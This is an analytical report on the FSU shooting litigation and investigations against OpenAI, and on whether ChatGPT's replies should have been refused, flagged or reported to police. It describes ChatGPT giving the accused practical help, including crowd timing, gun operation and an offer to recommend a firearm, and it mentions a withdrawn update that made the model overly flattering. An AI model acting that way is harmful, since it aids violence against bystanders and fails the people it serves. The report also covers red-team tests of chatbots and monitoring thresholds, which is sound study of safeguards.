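The Florida Attorney General's Office published a list of the records it subpoenaed from OpenAI in April 2026. It sought the company's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, on cooperating with police, and on reporting crimes. This request covered 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 and included the date of every policy change. The office also sought charts of OpenAI's leadership and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the attack, and the company's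 public statements about the shooting.

These requests suggest prosecutors wanted to know who was responsible for safety rules and when the rules changed. The published list does not mention safety tests, design documents or internal alerts about the accused's account. Alerts would be the most direct evidence of what OpenAI knew that morning. Prosecutors may have sought them separately, since the company says it is cooperating.

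Uthmeier acknowledged in April that the investigation was entering uncharted territory, and PBS described it as rare. The attack took place in a single circuit, so the Office of Statewide Prosecution is probably relying on a provision in section 16.56 that treats internet-related crimes as occurring in every circuit.

Uthmeier's office said the investigation was still open on 1 June 2026, and press reports in September described it as ongoing. Neither his office nor those reports mentioned charges against OpenAI or its employees.

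### The civil suits

*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the federal suit by Tiru Chabba's widow, names OpenAI and the accused as defendants. Claims Journal (2026) called it at least the second American lawsuit to accuse OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting. Her lawyers make three main kinds of claim against the company.

The first is negligence, meaning that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992) that people whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk generally have a duty to guard against it. Joshi's lawyers also argue that OpenAI took on a special duty by promising to develop AI that benefits "all of humanity". A mission statement is a weak basis for a legal duty because it is not a specific promise that anyone at FSU relied on. In a separate count of gross negligence, the lawyers allege that OpenAI knowingly ignored the danger,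 and they seek punitive damages.

The second claim is defective design. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. They list safer alternatives, including software that assesses a user's intent, a memory that tracks warning signs and human review of dangerous conversations. Joshi's husband took no part in the conversations at issue, but Florida has allowed injured bystanders to bring product claims since *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976).

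Her lawyers also have to show that ChatGPT is a product. They point out that OpenAI calls it one, and they say that everyone receives the same uncustomised copy. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that ChatGPT built up a relationship with the accused.

The third claim, failure to warn, is harder to apply to a deliberate attack. An on-screen warning would have reached the accused, who presumably already knew his questions were dangerous. A general warning to the public would not have told Chabba to avoid the Student Union that day. The claim makes more sense as an argument that OpenAI should have alerted the police, but when companies must report their users is a separate question.

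Two survivors filed nearly identical federal suits on 14 July 2026, *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Both also sue Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, alleging that he personally approved decisions about ChatGPT's design and safety. Their lawyers describe flattery, personality, memory and human review as design features that OpenAI's engineers control. This focuses the suits on how the company built the system rather than on what any one answer said, which could help the survivors support their product claim and counter the free speech defence.

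In their design allegations, Joshi's and the survivors' lawyers both cite an update that can't have shaped ChatGPT's replies to the accused, because OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting. OpenAI withdrew the update because it made ChatGPT too flattering. This may show that the company's testing missed flattery, but not that the version he used was equally flattering. Joshi's lawyers also describe rushed testing of several models without identifying which one he was using.

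Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman injured in the attack, filed the suit that Sutton reported in August, according to *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026). Robert Morales's family said in April that it would also sue, but it is unclear whether it has. The case numbers of the Joshi, Askins and Mall suits include three different judges' initials. Unless the court brings the cases together, the judges could reach different conclusions about the same messages.

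### The state's consumer-protection suit

Uthmeier's office sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on 1 June 2026. The announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), accuses them of hiding ChatGPT's risks, suppressing internal warnings and marketing the chatbot to children. The state wants damages and an end to the practices it calls deceptive.

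The state's consumer protection case may be the easiest to prove, because it depends largely on whether OpenAI misled consumers about safety. The state could win on that point without showing that ChatGPT influenced the accused, so a victory would establish little about responsibility for the shooting. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act also excludes claims for personal injury or death, so the state can't use it to recover damages for the people killed or wounded at FSU.

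### Could OpenAI have known, and did it have a duty to act?

According to Law360, OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

American law generally does not require people to stop strangers from committing crimes. It makes exceptions for special relationships, such as between a prison and its inmates, and for people who create the danger themselves. OpenAI's argument is strongest against the claim that it failed to act, because no employee is known to have seen the messages. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI did more than fail to act, since its own system supplied the answers.

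The best Florida precedent for the plaintiffs may be *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp.* (1997), in which a man bought a rifle while drunk and used it to shoot his former girlfriend. The Florida Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable to the victim if it sells a gun to a buyer it knows is drunk, so the buyer's crime does not automatically excuse the seller.

However, K-Mart supplied the weapon, and its shop assistant could see the customer. OpenAI supplied information about weapons the accused had obtained elsewhere. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI "knew" everything its software had processed, or only what the software had flagged or a person had read. The plaintiffs have a stronger case on what OpenAI should have known, which is often enough for negligence, than on what it actually knew.

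### Did the answers cause the harm?

Causation is probably the hardest issue for the injured survivors and bereaved families. In a Florida negligence case, jurors normally ask whether the defendant's carelessness contributed substantially to the harm and whether the harm would have happened without it. The survivors' lawyers allege that Ikner "would have been unable" to carry out the attack without ChatGPT. This claim goes well beyond the public evidence, since he already had guns and knew the campus.

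The plaintiffs' lawyers could make the more modest argument that a refusal or a question about his purpose might have interrupted him. People in crisis sometimes change course when someone intervenes. But the plaintiffs would have to show that such a response would more likely than not have interrupted him, and the published messages reveal little about how he would have reacted. Evidence that he waited for the busy period ChatGPT had named, or reread its instructions in the car, would help them more.

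OpenAI also says that the same information was available from public sources. Brown makes a related argument in *Reason*, urging readers to consider where else the accused could have found it. This is a good defence against the claim that a particular fact made the attack possible, but a weaker one against the claim that OpenAI was careless, because OpenAI could have been careless in providing information that others also provided. ChatGPT may also have had the user's earlier questions available when it answered, which is not usually true of a web page.

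If the plaintiffs prove causation, OpenAI could owe large damages even if jurors thought the gunman was far more to blame. In *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a negligent business could not reduce what it owed by assigning part of the fault to a deliberate attacker. The legislature has since changed that rule for many suits against property owners, but probably not for a case like this one.

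### Does free speech protect the answers?

OpenAI's opponents have also had to answer a free speech argument, because the First Amendment limits damages suits as well as criminal laws. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow tells the court that the amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct.

Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for information that readers misuse or that turns out to be dangerous. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book were not a product. The plaintiffs' best reply is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), where another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it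 intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

A Florida judge has already considered a free speech defence for a chatbot. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that free speech protections barred her claims, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss them on that ground, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). WUFT (2025) reported that she rejected the argument "at least for now". She also let the product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

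The ruling helps the FSU plaintiffs, especially those who focus on design features, but it came early in the case and doesn't bind the federal judges in Tallahassee. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, supported an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It regards civil liability itself as a possible threat to speech.

Hunters, novelists and worried students have lawful reasons to ask the questions the accused asked, and a company afraid of lawsuits might refuse to answer any of them. A court could reduce that danger by basing liability on the company's failure to respond to the combination of questions, but it would then have to explain how much warning is enough to require a response.

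### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information supplied by someone else, so a person defamed in a social media post usually has to sue whoever wrote it. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create or develop.

Joshi's lawyers expect OpenAI to raise this defence, and they argue that ChatGPT composes its own answers. They have the better argument, because the suits are about ChatGPT's replies, which no other person wrote, and not the questions the accused typed. At a 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the law's protection. The Court decided the case without resolving the point.

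OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT draws on other people's writing, especially when it searches the web. That argument might help with a reply that closely repeated a web page about the Student Union, but much less with the offer to recommend a gun or an answer that applied general facts about news coverage to FSU. Law360's short accounts of the dispute mention foreseeability, the duty to warn and free speech but not Section 230, so OpenAI may be relying mainly on other defences.

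Section 230 could also come up in a criminal case. It expressly exempts federal criminal statutes but overrides inconsistent state laws. If a court held that ChatGPT's answers were information provided by someone else, OpenAI could try to use Section 230 as a defense against state charges in Florida.

Other lawsuits have not yet settled these questions. In April 2026, a California federal judge let a man's estate continue a suit claiming that ChatGPT drove him to kill his mother and himself, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. The judge ruled that the case could go ahead alongside a related one in state court, but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

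### The proposed criminal penalties

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Reynolds (2026) reports in *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* that the plan would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the AI product. It would target those with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, release and safety settings. They could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor or a ban on operating in Florida for a period. Lawmakers won't consider the idea until March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

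The proposal suggests that Uthmeier sees a gap in current law, though he has not said that his investigation will fail without a new law. As described, the proposal would base liability on control over the chatbot. That would avoid the biggest problem with the principal theory, which is finding a person at OpenAI who intended the shooting.

Another explanation for the proposal casts less doubt on the current case. Florida punishes first-degree murder with death or life imprisonment, neither of which can be imposed on a company, so fines and court monitoring are more practical penalties. Legislators also sometimes pass laws to clarify existing rules, so the proposal would not prove that OpenAI's conduct was legal in 2025.

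A new law could not be used to prosecute OpenAI over the FSU shooting, because the US Constitution bars states from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it occurred. Uthmeier's investigation therefore depends on the law as it stood on 17 April 2025.

The proposed law's effect on future cases would depend largely on its wording. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) describes penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes", but a chatbot can't commit a crime under present law. Legislators would have to decide whether answering a factual question counts as taking part in a crime, and whether a company that took reasonable precautions could still be guilty. If the law didn't require fault, a company could be convicted over one bad answer among billions. Requiring proof that the company ignored a known and serious danger would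 be fairer, but prosecutors would then face much of the same difficulty that Uthmeier's prosecutors face now.

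## Should the conversations have been refused, flagged or reported?

OpenAI could have intervened in three ways: ChatGPT could have refused to answer, staff could have reviewed the conversation, or the company could have referred it to the police. Based on the published messages, ChatGPT should have stopped giving practical help once the accused had asked about both a shooting at FSU and how to operate a gun, and a reviewer should have seen the conversation. The case for a police referral before 17 April 2025 is weak, and there was very little time to make one that day.

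### What happened in this case

ChatGPT refused nothing in the published exchanges from that morning, but three days earlier, according to Florida Phoenix, it broke off a sexual role-play when the accused pushed for more extreme content. That request was objectionable by itself, whereas most of his questions about guns and crowds could have come from an ordinary user.

ChatGPT told Ikner about 988, the American suicide and crisis line, at least once according to WCTV and only twice according to Joshi's *Complaint*. The counts may cover different things, because ChatGPT could mention 988 without using its standard hotline reply.

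Two hotline prompts would be few for someone who made suicidal remarks from March 2024 until the day of the attack. But nobody has published how many of his messages called for one, or the dates of the two prompts. The dates matter because a hotline number given in the spring of 2024 would have been little use to him a year later.

Four months after the shooting, OpenAI described one possible cause in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that parts of ChatGPT's safety training can weaken in long exchanges, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later. It is unclear whether this happened here, since the accused spread his messages over many conversations.

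Even less is known about human review. Joshi's lawyers allege that ChatGPT did not flag Ikner's question about a shooting at FSU, but an internal alert would not appear in the chat log, which contains only what the user and the chatbot wrote. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company announced in November 2022 that it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. It has not said whether those methods flagged Ikner's account or whether an employee read any of his conversations before the attack.

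OpenAI told police about the account only afterwards, and there is no public sign that it considered a police referral earlier.

### Why harmless questions can be alarming together

The subjects the accused raised on 17 April show the problem. The table lists them in their most likely order, although the order of the prison, crowd and gun questions is uncertain.

| Subject | An ordinary reason to ask | What the other messages add |
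|---|---|---|
| Self-worth and despair | A failed attempt to date someone | Suicidal remarks over the past year |
| The country's reaction to a shooting at FSU | Fear of a shooting, or an essay | He studies at FSU and is in despair |
| How many victims attract news coverage, then the same for FSU | Interest in the press | He has just asked about a shooting there |
| What happens to school shooters, and prisons in Florida | Coursework | He may be thinking about the attacker's future |
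| When the Student Union is busiest | Avoiding a queue | The building is on the campus he has been asking about |
| How to operate a shotgun and a Glock | Hunting or target practice | He has asked about casualties and a crowded place |

Each subject has innocent explanations, but a single one rarely covers them all. A hunter might ask about a shotgun's safety, but he would be unlikely to ask the same morning how many victims it would take for a shooting at his university to make the news. A student frightened of shootings might ask about news coverage but probably wouldn't need to know how to fire a Glock. An intention to attack FSU would explain all of the questions.

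A system has to keep a record of earlier warning signs, including those from other conversations, and use them to interpret each new request. Ikner's question about the Student Union contained no violent language, so a filter that checked only that message for such language would have let it through. The system also needs to let old warning signs expire. Otherwise, a political science student who once asked about Timothy McVeigh might get guarded answers about guns for years.

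OpenAI's monitoring could in principle have used all of the accused's stored conversations, even those that ChatGPT could not draw on in a reply.

Ikner's suicidal remarks further complicate the question of reporting. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it did not refer self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is reasonable for people who are a danger only to themselves, but a company that treats suicide and violence as separate kinds of case may overlook someone who shows signs of both.

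### OpenAI's rules in April 2025

Six days before the shooting, OpenAI issued a new version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* required ChatGPT to refuse help when a user indicated an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in another context. If the purpose was unclear, ChatGPT should normally assume the best and answer, unless another rule forbade it. ChatGPT should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse.

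OpenAI illustrated the difference with a geometry problem. ChatGPT should refuse to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who wants to build one, but it should calculate the same volume for a user who hasn't suggested any such plan.

By that standard, many of ChatGPT's answers to the accused probably followed the rules, since no published message states that he meant to shoot anyone. OpenAI had also told its model not to ask users for their reasons as a way of deciding whether to help, which complicates the criticism that ChatGPT should have asked why he wanted to know. The rules allowed the question ChatGPT did ask about his purpose because it was meant to improve a recommendation.

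By 11:54 the accused had arguably indicated his purpose without stating it. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to try to prevent imminent harm when it identified a dangerous situation. In one of the company's examples, a user writes that he wants to shoot someone. ChatGPT should suggest that he talk to someone he trusts or seek professional support, and it should not offer advice on getting a gun. ChatGPT's offer to recommend a firearm to the accused was close to the reply OpenAI had ruled out.

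OpenAI's rules for users were stricter than its rules for the model. The usage policies in force in April 2025 dated from that January. An earlier version included a warning against using the service to "develop or use weapons", according to EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*. Such a rule gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but only once it notices what the user is doing.

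Neither set of rules explained when OpenAI would call the police. In August 2025 the company wrote that it might do so if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In a June 2025 case, staff looked for "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from an OpenAI vice president to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). A similar test probably applied in April 2025. The published messages from before 17 April would almost certainly not have met it, because they include no stated intention, target or date.

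### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI now uses a looser test for police referral. It wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, that it notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. Reviewers can find such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible in recent months, but the company did not answer when Global News asked for the date of the change.

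The April document also describes the steps before a referral. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context, looking at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. The accused's messages on the last morning would have a much better chance of reaching police under this process if an automated system flagged them early enough.

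OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses scattered warning signs with "safety summaries", which are short notes on earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk case. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of conversations about harming others, safe responses improved by 16 per cent within long single conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, they improved by 52 per cent across several conversations.

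Those figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rates. A 16 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 58 per cent or from 80 to 93 per cent. The company found that users had no meaningful preference between chats with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries don't spoil ordinary use. But it did not publish how often they led ChatGPT to treat harmless conversations as dangerous. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, which could affect a user's later conversations.

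Further changes came on 30 October 2026. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, and will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm attacks caused. These limits would probably have shortened its answers to the accused about earlier shootings and victim numbers. ChatGPT can apply them without guessing anyone's intentions, but students and researchers will lose some legitimate answers.

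OpenAI also announced tighter limits on practical weapons information for users under 18, even those who show no violent intent. The accused was 20, so these limits would not have applied to him. ChatGPT would have answered him more cautiously only under a separate rule, which applies after warning signs in recent chats. OpenAI did not define those signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

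ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. In April 2025 the company had told its model never to quit a conversation about mental health. The two policies conflict when a user is both suicidal and thinking about killing others. Ending the chat would stop the practical help, but it could cut the user off just after he has admitted that something is wrong.

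### How well do chatbots refuse?

Outside tests suggest that refusals remained unreliable a year after the attack. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violence. Eight were typically willing to help, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI consistently refused, which puts ChatGPT among the eight. In March 2026, ASIS, an association of security professionals, quoted the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, as writing that the requests should have met "an immediate and total refusal".

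Two chatbots consistently refused, which shows that the others could have done better. But the testers made their violent interests fairly plain. A chatbot that passed their test might still have answered the accused, who asked his questions without stating a plan.

Mark Follman, a reporter at *Mother Jones*, ran a test closer to the FSU case. He asked ChatGPT about choosing a rifle and mentioned well-known school massacres. Longreads (2026) says his investigation revealed the limits of the newer safeguards. One reporter's conversations can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Longreads featured his work two days before OpenAI announced its safety summaries, so it may not reflect how ChatGPT behaves with those summaries in place.

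Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group, cited the FSU shooting in a 2026 report that called for stronger safeguards. The group claims that AI is making mass shootings worse, according to a summary by the Florida radio station 1250 WHNZ (*AI Report*, 2026). The summary includes no figures for this claim, and the FSU case alone can't establish a trend.

Members of Congress similarly wrote in a June 2026 letter to AI companies, released by Rep. Foushee's office (2026), that chatbots had "reinforced, rather than dissuaded" harm, including mass shootings. In the published FSU messages, ChatGPT's failure to dissuade Ikner is much clearer than any reinforcement.

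### The account in British Columbia

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had banned one of the attacker's ChatGPT accounts in June 2025, after an automated system detected it and staff reviewed it. OpenAI did not tell the police because reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning. Some employees had been alarmed enough to consider a police referral, Michigan Public reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

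The failure in the Canadian case came after OpenAI had noticed the account and a person had read the messages, so better detection alone would not have brought in the police. There is no public evidence that detection worked at all in the FSU case.

The Canadian case also shows how little a ban can achieve. The attacker used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after their name became public. If OpenAI had banned Ikner, he too could have opened another account or switched to a different chatbot. A ban without further contact with the user may even leave the company knowing less about someone it considers dangerous.

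OpenAI would refer the Canadian account to police under its newer rules, according to O'Leary. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman apologised in April 2026 for not having done so. This is a significant concession, but the company made it after learning what the user went on to do. A fairer check would be to apply the new rules to all the accounts it had banned for violence. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would review its earlier cases, but the company did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

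Even a correct referral might have come too late in Florida. The accused asked about a shooting at FSU roughly two and a half hours before the attack. In that time, an automated system would have had to flag the conversation, a reviewer would have had to read it, and the police would have had to identify and find him.

In a later Florida case, OpenAI reported a man who had told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. He had begun discussing the break-up with ChatGPT in March 2026, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news report. That was soon enough to arrest him before he hurt her, but the same process would have been too slow to help on the morning of the FSU attack. OpenAI has since promised direct contacts with Canadian police, which could shorten the handover to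 police.

### How many flags would be false?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches a huge population for something very rare. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 100 of them are planning an attack (this figure and those that follow are invented). An automated system flags 90 per cent of the planners and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. A second review then keeps 90 per cent of the flagged planners and 1 per cent of the other flagged users.

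| | After the automated system | After the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Real planners flagged | 90 | 81 |
| Other users flagged | About 1,200,000 | About 12,000 |
| Flags that are right | About 1 in 13,300 | About 1 in 150 |
| Real planners missed | 10 | 19 |

If OpenAI reported every remaining case, the police would receive about 12,000 reports a week, and more than 99 per cent would concern people who were not planning an attack. At five minutes a case, the second review of 1.2 million flags would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. The result could be worse than the table shows, because the alarming words that triggered a mistaken automated flag may also mislead the reviewer.

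The same arithmetic shows why combining warning signs helps. In this example, the chance that a user is a planner is about 1 in 12 million before any sign appears. If each sign is 20 times as common among planners as among other users, one sign raises the chance to about 1 in 600,000, still far too low to act on. Four signs raise it to about 1 in 75, and five to about 1 in 5. The real gain would be smaller, because this calculation treats the signs as independent and in practice they overlap. Someone who asks about one school shooting is more likely to ask about another.

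False alarms also differ in how much harm they do. If ChatGPT wrongly refuses to explain a shotgun, a hunter has to consult the manual. If a reviewer wrongly reads a private conversation, the user loses some privacy and may never know. A mistaken police visit can be frightening and, for someone in crisis, dangerous. OpenAI should therefore require much less evidence for a refusal than for human review, and the most evidence for a police referral. By that standard, the accused's questions about a shooting at FSU and about guns were enough for ChatGPT to withhold practical help, even if they left doubt about what he intended.

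OpenAI said it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 15 a week. That is far below the 12,000 in the example, so its reviewers must be much more selective, its detector must raise fewer false alarms, or both. The total doesn't show how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI didn't break the referrals down by outcome or say how many chats it ended or accounts it banned.

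### Wider reporting and privacy

Supporters of wider reporting point out that companies now decide for themselves what to do with alarming messages. The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC calls this a governance gap and argues that restricting access to chatbots would not close it. US federal law allows but does not require companies to disclose messages in an emergency, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the case of the man who threatened his former girlfriend.

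A legal duty can change how much companies report. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports to the national clearinghouse between January and June 2026. The comparison with violence is limited because an intention to kill is harder to identify than an illegal image.

There are also signs that OpenAI's own staff wanted more reporting. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2026 that employees had raised alarms over how the company handled violent threats, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). Anthropic has also reported a user, a Florida woman who had described violent ideas to Claude and now faces a felony charge, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026).

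The main objection is that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch everyone more closely. The law professor Michael Geist makes this argument in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He warns that a low threshold for reporting could expose innocent users to police investigations, and that the duty could spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. Many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report people to the police, as Al-Sibai wrote at the time.

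Reporting could also make dangerous people harder to notice. 虎嗅网 raises the possibility that users who fear surveillance will censor themselves, including some who need help. The accused told ChatGPT things that he apparently told few other people. If he had expected the police to read them, he might have asked a friend or a counsellor for help, or told nobody.

Supporters of reporting can reply that OpenAI already scans conversations, so a duty to report only once an employee has found a credible threat would require no new scanning. This is persuasive for a case like the one in British Columbia, where staff had already read the messages. It is less persuasive in general, because a company that faced penalties for missed threats would have a strong reason to scan more and report doubtful cases.

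The man who threatened his former girlfriend told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. Police also had the threatening messages he had sent directly to the woman, so the case didn't depend on his chats alone. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The referral seems justified whether or not he had a gun, because he had named a victim and a deadline. Ikner named neither in the messages made public.

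Geist would require companies to publish their standards for referring users and the number of referrals they make each year. Publication would not have sent the British Columbia account to the police, but it would have let outsiders criticise the threshold before the attack. Canadian officials and OpenAI have also discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC. Threat assessment specialists could look for other evidence before involving the police. This would reduce the harm from false alarms, but the specialists would still need access to private messages.

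A narrow duty to report, limited to credible threats that a human reviewer has already identified, would address much of the privacy objection. It should come with published figures on flags, referrals and outcomes, because the total number of referrals alone can't show whether the threshold is too high or too low. OpenAI plans to release its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data. It will cover only the second half of 2026, so it is unlikely to explain what the company's systems did with Ikner's messages.
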